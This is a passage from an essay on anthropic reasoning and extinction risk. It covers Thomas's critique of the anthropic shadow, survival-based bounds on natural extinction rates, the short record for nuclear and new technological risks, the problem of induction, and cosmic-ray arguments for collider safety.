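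The change is small because species with a high extinction rate can become observers only if they do so quickly. Suppose that species typically die out after 1,000 years, while becoming observers takes a million years on average. Very few species will succeed, but those that do will have taken about 1,000 years, so they will find only a short record of past survival. If becoming observers takes two steps instead of one, the record will typically be about 2,000 years long. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still strong evidence against a high extinction rate.

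The fixed-time model removes this evidence because no species can become observers early. Its adjusted likelihood is

$$\mathcal{L}^*(\mu) = e^{-\mu(t-\tau)}$$

where τ now stands for the time needed to reach observerhood. If that time is 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of a 200,000-year record count. The less strict ceiling then rises from 1 in 87,000 per year to about 1 in 2,200. If observerhood takes the whole 200,000 years, every extinction rate has the same likelihood, and the record appears to be no evidence at all.

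Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this fixed-time model implausible. If the extinction rate was 1 in 10,000 per year and observerhood takes exactly 200,000 years, they put humanity's chance of lasting that long at 1 in 200 million, although their own formula gives about 1 in 485 million. Anyone who accepts that humans were that lucky should also consider whether they might have been lucky in a different way, by developing science unusually early, but the model rules that out.

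The increasing-rate and several-step models can produce nearly the same result, but only with extreme assumptions. The several-step model, for example, needs about 16 steps to make a 200,000-year record typical at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 per year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that observers would then have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing within 10,000 years.

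Archaeology also suggests that the timing was not fixed. The behaviour that archaeologists call modern, such as making symbolic art, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago. Parts of Africa have evidence of art and advanced tools from as early as 164,000 years ago. This evidence falls well short of fossil dating, but a difference of more than 100,000 years between human communities is hard to reconcile with a strict timetable.

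Researchers can sometimes check directly whether humans were lucky to survive. Ćirković and colleagues call the Toba eruption perhaps the one existential catastrophe that almost happened, and cite research suggesting that it may have left only about 1,000 people alive. If the eruption was that severe, other large animals should also have suffered. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point to genetic evidence that most great ape populations did not collapse at about that time, though eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans may be exceptions. This makes it less likely that humans survived Toba only by extraordinary luck.

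### Thomas's reply

These corrections all assume that a selection effect weakens the evidence from survival. Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, rejects that assumption in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that the difficulty of having had different evidence does not matter in itself.

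Thomas considers disasters that might end all life on Earth but often would not, and makes three claims about them.

- **A.** The long survival of life is evidence that such disasters are rare.
- **B.** Given that life has survived, the number of past disasters is evidence that their true rate is higher than the observed rate.
- **C.** These two effects cancel out, so the historical record as a whole supports a true rate close to the observed one.

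In Thomas's view, those who argue for an anthropic shadow rely on claim B and overlook claim A.

Much of the appeal of the shadow idea comes from an analogy with fishing. Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She cannot learn from her catch how many small fish are in the pond, because the net could not have caught them. The argument is that people likewise cannot learn how common fatal disasters are from a history that could not have contained one.

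Thomas changes one detail by supposing that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, and that Sarah knows this. The large holes are now good evidence that there are no small fish. Sarah still could not have caught one, but her evidence is much better because the size of the holes depends on what is in the pond. Human existence is like this second net, since people are more likely to exist today if fatal disasters are rare.

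Thomas makes the same point about survivorship bias, the mistake of treating survivors as typical. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, the absence of fatal heart attacks among them is no evidence about the diet. If the researcher had chosen the same ten people at random when they were young, their survival would be evidence about the diet. Thomas asks which kind of sample humans resemble, and answers by starting with an ordinary coin and changing one feature at a time.

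Jacob wants to know how often his coin lands heads. If he flips it many times and gets heads in 40 per cent of the flips, he should become confident that the chance is close to 40 per cent. Now suppose that his dog, Gemma, watches. Each time the coin lands heads, she barks with a known probability, but on this occasion she never barks. If there were *k* heads and the chance that she stays quiet after each one is *Q*, the probability that she never barks is

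$$Q^k$$

This number does not depend on the coin's chance of landing heads, so once Jacob has counted the heads, he can learn nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence.

An eruption corresponds to heads, and a fatal eruption to a bark. Ćirković and colleagues' own formula for a series of disasters has the same structure. In the notation used above, the probability that *k* disasters happen in *N* periods and that observers survive them all is

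$$\binom{N}{k} P^k (1-P)^{N-k} Q^k$$

If *Q* is known, the last factor is the same for every value of *P*. The rest of the formula is the ordinary one for coin flips, so it supports Thomas's conclusion about the rate of disasters.

A critic can reply that barking does not kill Jacob, while a fatal eruption would have prevented people from existing. Thomas therefore introduces two observers. Jack lives on Earth and knows that his ancestors survived every eruption. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, and studies Earth's history. Unlike Jack, she could have found that an eruption had killed everyone on Earth.

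Jill can clearly learn from the fact that life on Earth survived. Thomas argues that Jack can learn just as much, because the two can share every relevant fact except who they are. Both can know the number of eruptions, the chance of surviving each one, and that Jack and Jill both exist. Given everything else they know, the probability of being Jack rather than Jill does not depend on the true rate of eruptions, so learning "I am Jack" or "I am Jill" should not change anyone's estimate of that rate.

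### What the factor of 5.5 means

The arithmetic behind the 5.5 is correct. If people already know that the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 per period, and that they survived, they should expect to find eruptions in only about 1 period in 11. But people usually know how many eruptions there were and want to estimate the chance, and they cannot simply use the 5.5 in reverse to do that.

Suppose, for example, that survivors look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. As before, each eruption has a 1 in 10 chance of leaving survivors. The survivors are considering only two values for the chance of an eruption per period, 1 in 2 (the supposedly corrected figure) and 1 in 11 (the observed frequency).

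| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Which chance it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival through all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 1 in 2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

The three rows correspond to Thomas's claims A, B and C. Given survival, a single eruption favours the higher chance, as in the argument for the shadow, but survival itself favours the lower chance far more strongly. The combined result, 72 to 1, is the same as Jacob would get if his coin landed heads once in 11 flips.

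Thomas compares the mistake to base-rate neglect, in which someone interprets a medical test without considering how common the disease is. A negative result may be strong evidence that a patient is healthy, but a doctor who had excellent reason to think the patient was ill should still weigh that reason. Similarly, the number of eruptions should be used to adjust an estimate that already takes survival into account.

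The same reasoning applies when every eruption is fatal. Survivors will find no past eruptions, and a long record should make them confident that the chance of one is close to zero. An estimate of exactly zero will probably be too low, because the true chance cannot be lower and may be slightly higher. The same is true of estimating the chance of heads as zero for a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row. This is a reason to use a sensible prior instead of the raw frequency, and it does not depend on whether observers exist.

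### The corrected likelihoods

Thomas finds the same mistake in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' adjustment. Their formula takes it as given that humans survived long enough to become observers, and measures only what the length of the record adds. But becoming observers is itself evidence of a low extinction rate, because a species with a high rate would probably have died out first. The formula also leaves out a more specific fact, that humans became observers within the time they have already existed.

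The likelihood of all this evidence is

$$\mathcal{L}^{**}(\mu) = P(T \ge t \ge S \mid \mu) = F_S(t) \times e^{-\mu t}$$

where $F_S(t)$ is the chance that humans become observers within *t* years, provided that they last that long. For natural risks, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that this chance does not depend on the extinction rate. It therefore multiplies the likelihood of every rate by the same number and makes no difference to how the rates compare. The original ceilings of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000 return unchanged.

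This holds even in the fixed-time model. If a species always takes 200,000 years to produce observers, it must first survive that long, which is much more likely if the extinction rate is low. The adjusted formula divides out the chance of surviving the waiting time, and Thomas restores that factor.

The correction also applies to Tegmark and Bostrom. If survival since the Big Bang counts as evidence, the likelihood of a given average time τ between sterilising events is the chance that a region lasts 13.7 billion years with that τ. Tegmark and Bostrom put the lower limit on τ at 2.5 billion years. By the same standard, Thomas gets 4.5 billion, so their limit was safe but lower than necessary. On Thomas's view, the age of the universe is enough to reject the idea that a typical region is sterilised every 10,000 years.

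### Whether survivors should bet on safety

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier essay by Toby Crisford, reached much the same conclusion as Thomas. Crisford tests it with a game of Russian roulette that has two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. The player must play again, and may keep the gun or switch.

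Players who always keep the same gun have about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, while players who always switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance, since they must use the dangerous gun once. If survivors could learn nothing from surviving, it would make no difference whether they kept the gun or switched. In the comments, Jonas Moss at first argued that survivors had learned nothing, because they could never observe their own death. Moss later withdrew this argument, partly because it meant treating survival as certain when estimating the danger but as uncertain when deciding what to do next.

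A similar exchange followed Thomas's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Rose (2024) opened a thread with the same title, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. A commenter, Will Howard, imagined a game in which drawing a red ball from a jar means extinction. After many safe draws, the player must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10 per cent chance of extinction. Howard objected that every player who reaches this choice has seen only safe draws and will therefore draw again, even if the true chance of red is 20 per cent.

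The objection leaves out how many players reach the choice. Suppose that 1,000 players have jars with a 1 per cent chance of red, and another 1,000 have jars with a 50 per cent chance. After ten draws, about 904 players from the safer group and about one from the riskier group are still in the game, so nearly everyone who faces the choice is right to draw again. Howard simulated the original game, found that ordinary updating gave the best strategy, and withdrew the objection.

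These examples are persuasive because they replace a puzzling question about existence with one about who would do better. But they require a prior that gives both possibilities a non-negligible probability. Before changing his mind, Howard noted that someone who sees an apparently ordinary coin land heads 30 times in a row may still doubt that it is heavily biased, because it is hard to see how anyone could make such a coin.

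### Evidence about which observer one is

Thomas's argument depends on an assumption about self-locating evidence, which is evidence about which observer one is. Normally, if someone knows that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, they should be 50 per cent confident that it will. Thomas applies this rule to people who already know who they are. The alternative is to apply it to an imaginary person who knows general facts about the world but not who they are in it, and then ask how that person's views should change when they find out.

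The two approaches can disagree when the outcome affects how many people exist. If two worlds are equally probable, one with 10 people and the other with 100, someone who has no idea who they are has a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob in the small world and a 1 in 100 chance in the large one. Learning "I am Jacob" would therefore make the small world ten times as probable as the large one. Because fatal disasters reduce the number of people who ever live, this reasoning can make them seem more probable. The same reasoning is the basis of the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity is likely to end sooner than people would otherwise think.

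Thomas rejects the alternative approach because it would mean that a person could not estimate the chance of heads without first considering whether the coin flip might affect the number of people who ever live. That is a serious drawback to accept for the sake of a principle about someone who doesn't know who, where or when they are, and Thomas is content to "let the chips fall where they may" in that strange situation. The assumption is a choice, though it seems to be the more reasonable one, and Thomas admits that it is likely to be controversial.

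People who reject it still do not arrive at the anthropic shadow as its supporters described it. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter in Rose's thread, points out that Jack and Jill would still agree if they reasoned about their place in the world in the same way. Any increase in the estimated risk would apply to the Martian's estimate too, even though her existence never depended on the Earth's survival.

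The thread also compared the two best-known rules for self-locating evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers in the actual world. Under the self-indication assumption, their existence is also evidence for worlds with more observers. A commenter named Trammell considered one planet with at most two years of history, where the annual risk of extinction is initially equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10. For someone alive in the second year, both rules lower the probability of the higher risk from 50 per cent to 36 per cent, as ordinary updating would.

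Finnveden replied that the rules can disagree if there is more than one planet. With two planets, the self-sampling assumption gives a probability of 38.5 per cent, while the self-indication assumption still gives 36. Trammell attributed the difference to the doomsday argument, and Finnveden found this convincing. Under both assumptions, survivors still learn that the risk is probably lower, whereas a complete anthropic shadow would leave the probability at 50 per cent.

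To get that result, someone using the self-sampling assumption would have to include only observers at our stage of history in their reference class, the group of observers of which they consider themselves a random member. There would also have to be many inhabited planets. Survivors at that stage would then exist somewhere whether the risk was high or low, so finding oneself among them would be no evidence either way.

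Crisford considers this choice arbitrary. The right stage could be 4.5 billion years after a planet forms, 3.7 billion years after life begins or 100,000 years after language appears, and there is no obvious way to choose between them. Crisford also notes that Bostrom, who helped propose the anthropic shadow, argued elsewhere that such conclusions are trustworthy only if they do not depend heavily on the choice of reference class. Neither Trammell nor Finnveden could find an argument for this narrow class in Ćirković and colleagues' paper.

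Selection effects still matter for questions about planets in general. In the same thread, the writer Scott Alexander noted that most planets seem unable to support life, and that a selection effect explains why people live on one that can. He asked why such effects should change estimates of how common life-friendly conditions are, but not estimates of how common disasters are. Trammell saw no difference between the two cases. A long record is evidence that the Earth is hospitable, both in its atmosphere and in the rarity of its disasters, but not that other planets are. Observers had to appear on a planet where life was possible, so the Earth is not a random sample of planets, but this does not weaken the evidence about the Earth itself.

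A limited search found no published reply to Thomas from 2025 or 2026, but some recent work addresses related questions. A preprint by Burock (2025), *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that reasoning about selection effects applies to anything that may have been selected, not only to observers. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a method that uses all the evidence a person has while allowing that this evidence could have been different. They find that the choice of reference class does not affect their main conclusions as long as the class is large enough. They developed the method to study how common life is in the universe, but if this finding also holds for estimates of disaster rates, it would count against the narrow reference class that the anthropic shadow requires.

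## Why the record says less about new causes

If people can treat their own survival as ordinary evidence, as Thomas argues, they can be confident that the extinction rate has been low on average. The average says little about any one period. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues extend their model to a rate that changes over time. If μ(s) is the rate in year *s*, the chance of surviving *t* years is

$$P(T \ge t) = e^{-\Theta(t)\,t} \quad\text{where}\quad \Theta(t) = \frac{1}{t}\int_0^t \mu(s)\,ds$$

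Here Θ(*t*) is the average rate over the whole period. The integral adds up the risk from every year, and the chance of survival depends only on that total.

### A recent danger in a long record

Nuclear weapons first appeared in 1945, 81 years ago. Suppose that they and later inventions have together added 1 per cent a year to the chance of extinction. The chance of surviving all 81 years would be

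$$0.99^{81} \approx 0.44$$

Surviving such a period would take fairly ordinary luck. If the same 1 per cent annual risk had applied for 100,000 years, the chance of survival would have been less than 1 in 10⁴³⁶.

The long record cannot rule out the recent danger because 81 years barely affect the average. Spread over 100,000 years, the added risk is about 1 in 123,000 per year, well below the ceiling of 1 in 43,000. Yet if the recent danger continued at the same level, humanity would have a 63 per cent chance of dying out in the next century.

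The years since 1945 are a record of their own, but a short one. At a relative likelihood of one in ten, the ceiling is

$$\mu = \frac{2.30}{81} \approx 0.028$$

or about 2.8 per cent a year. At one in a million, it is about 16 per cent a year. Each possible cause has a record that starts when people are first exposed to it, and the ceiling rises as that record gets shorter.

| Possible cause | Years of exposure | Yearly ceiling, likelihood one in ten | Chance of extinction in a century at that rate |
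|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, eruptions and other natural causes | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.12% |
| Diseases that depend on farming and crowded settlements | About 10,000 | 1 in 4,300 | 2.3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 | 2.8% | 94% |
| A technology ten years old | 10 | 21% | Almost 100% |
| A technology nobody has built yet | 0 | None | No limit |

Because the record is so short, a person's estimate of the risk depends mostly on their prior. Someone who thought an added risk of 1 per cent a year and almost no added risk were equally likely should, after 81 safe years, lower the probability of the higher risk from 50 to 31 per cent. If the higher risk were instead 0.1 per cent a year, its probability would fall only from 50 to 48 per cent. A rate of 0.1 per cent a year means about a 1 in 10 chance of extinction per century, so the safe years since 1945 should hardly reassure anyone who already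 feared a danger of that size.

A high upper bound on the risk from new causes doesn't show that the risk itself is high. The EA Forum's reference entry *Anthropogenic existential risk* notes that people have faced natural risks throughout history and human-made ones for only about a century, so the upper bounds are very different. It adds that people generally take this to show that human-made risks are much higher, but a short record isn't evidence of danger. A new type of kettle also has a short safety record, and that doesn't make it likely to explode. The entry quotes Ord's view that humanity faces about a thousand times more human-made than natural risk over the next century. That comparison depends on judgements about particular technologies, which can't be derived from the length of the record.

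### The rate of nuclear war and its lethality

No two nuclear-armed states have attacked each other with nuclear weapons since 1945, so the ceiling of 2.8 per cent a year applies to the rate of such wars. It does not limit how lethal they would be, because none has happened. The 81-year record is equally compatible with one such war in a thousand killing everyone and with one in ten doing so. If wars occurred at the ceiling rate, the extinction risk would be about 1 in 35,000 per year in the first case and about 1 in 350 in the second.

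In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) consider a different way of counting. They define a nuclear war as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons, which includes the Second World War. One war in their 72 years of data implies a rate of 1 in 72 per year, but they give several reasons not to trust it. In 1945 only one country had the bomb, so it had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation. The danger also changes with international politics, and several later incidents might have ended differently. Finally, people could not have observed a past war that killed everyone, so the true rate may be higher than the historical rate. Thomas's reply also applies to this last reason, because survival is evidence that such wars are rare.

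Splitting the path to war into steps makes more use of history. Baum and colleagues describe a model published by Hellman in 2008 for a war between Russia and the United States that grows out of a crisis like the one over Cuba:

$$\lambda_{\text{war}} = \lambda_{\text{event}} \times P_1 \times P_2 \times P_3$$

The first term is how often something happens that could start such a crisis. *P*₁ is the chance that the event does start one, *P*₂ the chance that the crisis leads someone to use a nuclear weapon, and *P*₃ the chance that full-scale war follows. Hellman used history to set the first term at 0.06 per year and *P*₁ at 0.33. He had no history to draw on for *P*₂ and *P*₃, so he tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 for each. The results range from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 200 per year.

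The chance of 81 years without war is about 98 per cent at the bottom of that range and 67 per cent at the top, so the peace we have seen is only about one and a half times as likely under the lowest figure as under the highest. Even the historical inputs are uncertain. Baum and colleagues point out that Hellman found only three events that might have started such a crisis, and that with slightly different luck there might have been one or five.

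The chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone matters at least as much as the chance of the war itself. If one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, Hellman's range gives an extinction risk between 1 in 5 million and 1 in 200,000 per year. If one in ten would, the risk is between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 2,000 per year. Historians who agree about how close the world has come to nuclear war could therefore still disagree a hundredfold about the risk of extinction.

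### What one bad year shows

The illustrative estimate for the Cuban Missile Crisis put the chance of human extinction in 1962 at 1 in 3,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that this is more than 250 times their most optimistic upper bound on natural extinction risk.

The comparison is between the worst year of the nuclear age and a natural average. If 1962 had been the only year with any chance of nuclear war, the average risk over 81 years would be about 1 in 243,000 per year. That is below both ceilings for a 200,000-year record, but about twice the highest fossil estimate for mammals. Whether the nuclear age as a whole exceeds the natural ceiling depends on how dangerous the other 80 years were and on the assumed lethality of a nuclear war.

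Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take Kennedy's odds from his brother Robert's memoir of the crisis. The Harvard Gazette (2007) gives the same range but attributes it to historians. Since the numbers are identical, this is probably the same guess repeated rather than a second estimate.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a similar example from climate change. They cite a "ballpark" figure of 1 per cent for the chance of 20 degrees of warming, which would leave most of the planet too hot for people. They acknowledge that estimates of human-made risk rely "far more on speculation" than their estimates of natural risk.

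### What near misses add

Historians have documented many occasions when someone might have used a nuclear weapon and did not. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the British research institute Chatham House, lists 13 between 1962 and 2002, four of them in October and November 1962. In November 1979 an American warning centre mistook a training tape for a real attack, and a faulty computer chip caused another alarm there the following June. In 1995 Russian forces misidentified a research rocket. Baum and colleagues used broader criteria and listed 60 incidents.

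Counting more near misses does not change the ceiling on the risk of war unless there is separate evidence of how close each one came, because war was avoided every time. Suppose that each of the 13 incidents had the same chance of ending in war. That chance would have to be about 16 per cent to make the chance of escaping all 13 as low as one in ten. For 60 incidents, it would have to be about 4 per cent. Multiplying each figure by the matching number of incidents per year gives a war rate close to 2.8 per cent a year, which is the ceiling calculated from the 81 years alone.

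Such evidence exists, but historians interpret it differently. During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces dropped depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, its commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In other accounts, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky down, but the submarine was never close to firing. Baum and colleagues report both versions.

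Some discoveries have made the Cuban missile crisis look more dangerous. Lewis and Aghlani (2016) say in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* that all four submarines the Soviet Union sent to the Atlantic could launch a nuclear attack without approval from central command. According to the Harvard Gazette, former participants learned after the Cold War that Soviet commanders in Cuba could also fire nine short-range nuclear missiles at an invading force without asking Moscow. Most of Kennedy's advisers had urged him to bomb the missile sites and then invade. Facts like these raise the estimated risk for 1962 because they show that one step toward war was easier than American leaders believed.

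More broadly, researchers disagree about why all these incidents ended safely. Lewis and colleagues think the world has been lucky. They argue that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol, and ask how long people can rely on that. In *How Dangerous?*, Gavin (2020) stresses that no one has used a nuclear weapon since August 1945, despite many crises and even wars involving nuclear-armed states, and suggests that the Cuban crisis may have been the last real threat of thermonuclear war. Baum and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by Tertrais that goes further and finds no close call since the Second World War. A 2022 Chatham House paper acknowledges "a great deal of debate" about which cases count.

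If few of the nuclear incidents were dangerous, dangerous moments are rare, but the safeguards have had few real tests. If many were dangerous, the safeguards have passed many tests, and the people who refused to launch seem to be a dependable part of the system. *The unbearable lightness of luck*, a review of research on nuclear crises, warns that overconfidence in the ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. That is a reason not to rely too much on the second interpretation, since officers who expect someone else to stop a mistake may be less careful to avoid one.

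Governments keep some nuclear close calls classified, so the list of known incidents is incomplete. The political scientist Andrew Bennett argues that a better list could therefore help to set a lower bound on nuclear risk. It would give a minimum number of close calls, but estimating a minimum risk of war would also require judging how likely each incident was to lead to war.

### Which regularity to project

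The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a well-known warning against trusting a past record in his chapter *On Induction*. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell says the chicken would have benefited from a more refined view of how uniform nature is.

Russell's chicken example is, by itself, a weak argument for fearing technology. It shows that a run of safe days can end. The same is true of a run of sunrises, and Russell did not conclude that people should stop expecting the sun to rise. He held that each repetition makes another more probable but never certain, and that probability is always relative to the evidence a person has. Someone who has seen only white swans may reasonably expect the next one to be white, but should be less sure if they also know that colour varies within many species.

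Russell's sunrise example is closer to the case of extinction. People expect the sun to rise because the Earth rotates and nothing outside is about to stop it. A collision with a large object could stop the rotation without breaking the laws of motion. Similarly, whatever protected people from eruptions could keep working while something else killed them. The invention of nuclear weapons is further evidence, like the fact that colour varies, and the record of survival before 1945 does not reflect it.

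The American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked which of the many generalisations that fit a past record people may project into the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives two examples. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but a man in a room who is a third son doesn't support the claim that every man in the room is one. The two generalisations have the same form, but only the first is lawlike. It also applies to cases that never arose, so if the object in my hand were copper, it would conduct.

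Goodman's other example uses an invented word, "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and is examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and is not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These observations therefore seem to support the prediction that the first emerald examined after that date will be green, and also the prediction that it will be blue.

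The survival record also fits more than one generalisation. "No cause kills everyone" has held in every year of human history, and so has "no natural cause kills everyone". Unlike green and grue, these two are compatible, because the first implies the second. The second does not cover new technology. A real counterpart to grue would be the claim that nothing kills everyone until 2040 and then something does. Worrying about technology does not require a hypothesis that strange, only doubt that the broader generalisation is lawlike.

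If humans had lived through a different 200,000 years, with the same geology and astronomy but other eruptions and impacts, they would probably still have survived, because the same processes would have set how often disasters happened. But the record gives no reason to think that people 50,000 years ago would have survived if they had somehow had nuclear arsenals or engineered viruses, because survival in those years never depended on how people cope with such things.

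Projecting the broader generalisation therefore requires a reason why humans would survive causes of every kind. The obvious reasons are that humans are numerous, widespread and adaptable. These may be good reasons, but they are claims about lethality, and the evidence for them comes from knowing what people are like and how a given danger would reach them. The number of years survived adds little to that evidence.

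Goodman's own answer to the puzzle helps less here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he preferred terms that people have often used in earlier predictions, such as "green" rather than "grue". "Cause" and "natural cause" are both ordinary terms with long histories, so his rule does not clearly favour either.

A new cause falls outside the survival record only if there is some reason to think that what is new about it affects the danger. Without that condition, a defender of the survival argument could object that a sceptic can dismiss any record, since each year's influenza and weather are new too, and no one could learn from experience. A motor insurer ignores the colour of a customer's new car, but would not apply twenty years of safe driving to the same customer's first motorcycle. A new strain of influenza usually spreads and kills much as earlier strains did, so their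 record still applies. A thermonuclear weapon differs from a spear in how many people one decision can kill, which has an obvious bearing on extinction.

### Dangers that were new to our ancestors

Bostrom wrote in 2013 that humanity is introducing threats it has no record of surviving, so the age of the species is no strong reason for optimism. The best reply is that our ancestors also faced dangers that were new to them. They moved into deserts and the Arctic, caught diseases new to humans, and kept inventing weapons. The record therefore includes survival of some new dangers, though not of the ones Bostrom describes.

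This reply is partly right. Moving into a new climate tests the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, an ability that would also help against an unfamiliar technology. A species that died out whenever its circumstances changed would not have spread across the world. The survival record is therefore some evidence that a given new danger will not kill everyone.

Humanity's record of surviving new dangers is weaker evidence than the long list of them suggests, because few of them reached everyone at once. When one band of hunters moved into a colder valley, others stayed where they were. If the band died, the species lost a few dozen people, and the other bands could avoid that valley. A new disease in an isolated settlement likewise threatened only the people there. Many such events may have killed everyone involved without affecting the survival of the species. Humanity was protected partly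 by the separation of its groups, and that separation would not protect it from a danger that reached every group at once.

Some later novelties destroyed whole peoples. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for dating human-made existential risk from 1945 and for playing down genocide and the suffering of Indigenous peoples. The criticism is as much about what should count as a catastrophe as about how probable one is. It also affects the reply from past novelty, because in a record of the whole species the centuries of colonial conquest count as survival, even though whole peoples were destroyed.

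Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think it likely that our lineage drove some other human species extinct, and cite research on the Neanderthals. By their figures, the Neanderthals separated from our ancestors about 588,000 years ago and disappeared roughly 40,000 years ago. Just before they disappeared, the constant-rate formula would have put the upper limit on their natural extinction risk at about 1 in 240,000 per year. That limit may well have been correct for ice ages and eruptions, but it did not cover the arrival of a competitor they had not met for most of their history.

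The Neanderthals were far fewer than people are now and lived in a much smaller part of the world, so their extinction does not show that modern humans would fare as badly. But it does affect which past novelties belong on the list. A list drawn only from *Homo sapiens* contains no fatal cases, because a single one would have ended the species. A list covering all human species probably includes at least one new danger that caused an extinction, an outcome the survival argument treats as very unlikely.

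The reply also concerns typical new dangers, but the technology argument needs only one exceptional danger. Humanity's survival of bows, gunpowder and smallpox is good evidence that most new weapons and diseases leave survivors. It is much weaker evidence about the worst of them, because none of those earlier dangers could have reached everyone.

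## New technologies that nature has already tested

A new technology can use an old physical process. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, has collided protons at record energies since 2010. Its sixteen safe years are a very short record, and they only limit the chance that it destroys the Earth to about 14 per cent a year. At that level of risk, sixteen safe years would be one-tenth as likely as they would be with no risk.

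Physicists rely on evidence from cosmic rays instead of that figure. These fast particles from space have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can reach. If such collisions could destroy a planet, they should have done so long ago. In this case a very long record does seem to apply to a new machine, but physicists had to do a lot of work to show that the natural collisions were similar enough to those in a collider.

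### The natural collisions

The debate began with a different machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, which collides gold nuclei. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the possible disasters. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered vacuum decay, a black hole that swallows the Earth, and a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it could attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had converted the whole planet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, recounts that one of the reviewers, Frank Wilczek, had inadvertently helped start the public alarm with a published comment, although he called a strangelet disaster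 "not plausible".

Jaffe and colleagues argue that only energy packed into a tiny volume could trigger something new, so the natural collisions have to match the concentration of energy rather than the total. A batter who hits a baseball puts far more energy into the collision than two gold nuclei do, but that energy is spread through the whole ball.

For vacuum decay, they updated a 1983 estimate by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees. About 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at comparable energies have taken place in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us by now. RHIC's planners expected about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance that the machine would trigger a disaster is at most about

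$$\frac{2 \times 10^{11}}{10^{47}} = 2 \times 10^{-36}$$

Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. Counting only collisions between two such nuclei raises the limit to 2 × 10⁻²⁶, which is still extremely small.

Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for the selection effect and estimated that there is at most one natural catastrophe per billion years. They combined this limit with the reviewers' finding that nature produces such collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, and concluded that the yearly risk from accelerators is at most 10⁻¹². On Thomas's view, the correction for the selection effect was unnecessary.

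### Fast and slow debris

Strangelets were harder to rule out because cosmic rays that reach the Earth mostly hit light nuclei in the air, whereas RHIC collides gold with gold. The Moon is a better comparison because it has no atmosphere and its soil contains iron. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that over 5 billion years, cosmic-ray nuclei as heavy as gold have hit iron on the Moon about 2 × 10¹⁷ times at RHIC's energy or above. That is a million times the number of collisions RHIC would produce.

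However, debris from a collision at RHIC moves differently from debris made when a cosmic ray hits the Moon. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might come out almost at rest, just as the wreckage of two equal cars that crash head-on stays roughly where it is. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so the debris keeps moving, as it does when a moving car hits a parked one. A strangelet made that way would usually break apart in the lunar soil before it could stop and grow.

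To allow for this, the reviewers assumed that only one lunar strangelet in a million would count as evidence. The table gives their results for four kinds of collision. The lower energy comes from an older Brookhaven accelerator. It is about 1/2,000 of the higher energy per particle, when both are converted to the energy of a cosmic ray hitting a stationary target.

| Collisions counted | Number on the Moon in 5 billion years | Ceiling on the chance of disaster in ten years of RHIC |
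|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |

Natural collisions are rarer the more closely they resemble the artificial ones, and the closest match in the table gives a ceiling of 1, which is no limit. Jaffe and colleagues prefer the first row because theory suggests that lower energies are more likely to produce strangelets and that iron works nearly as well as gold. They may well be right, but the reassuring figure then depends on theory as well as on the Moon's survival.

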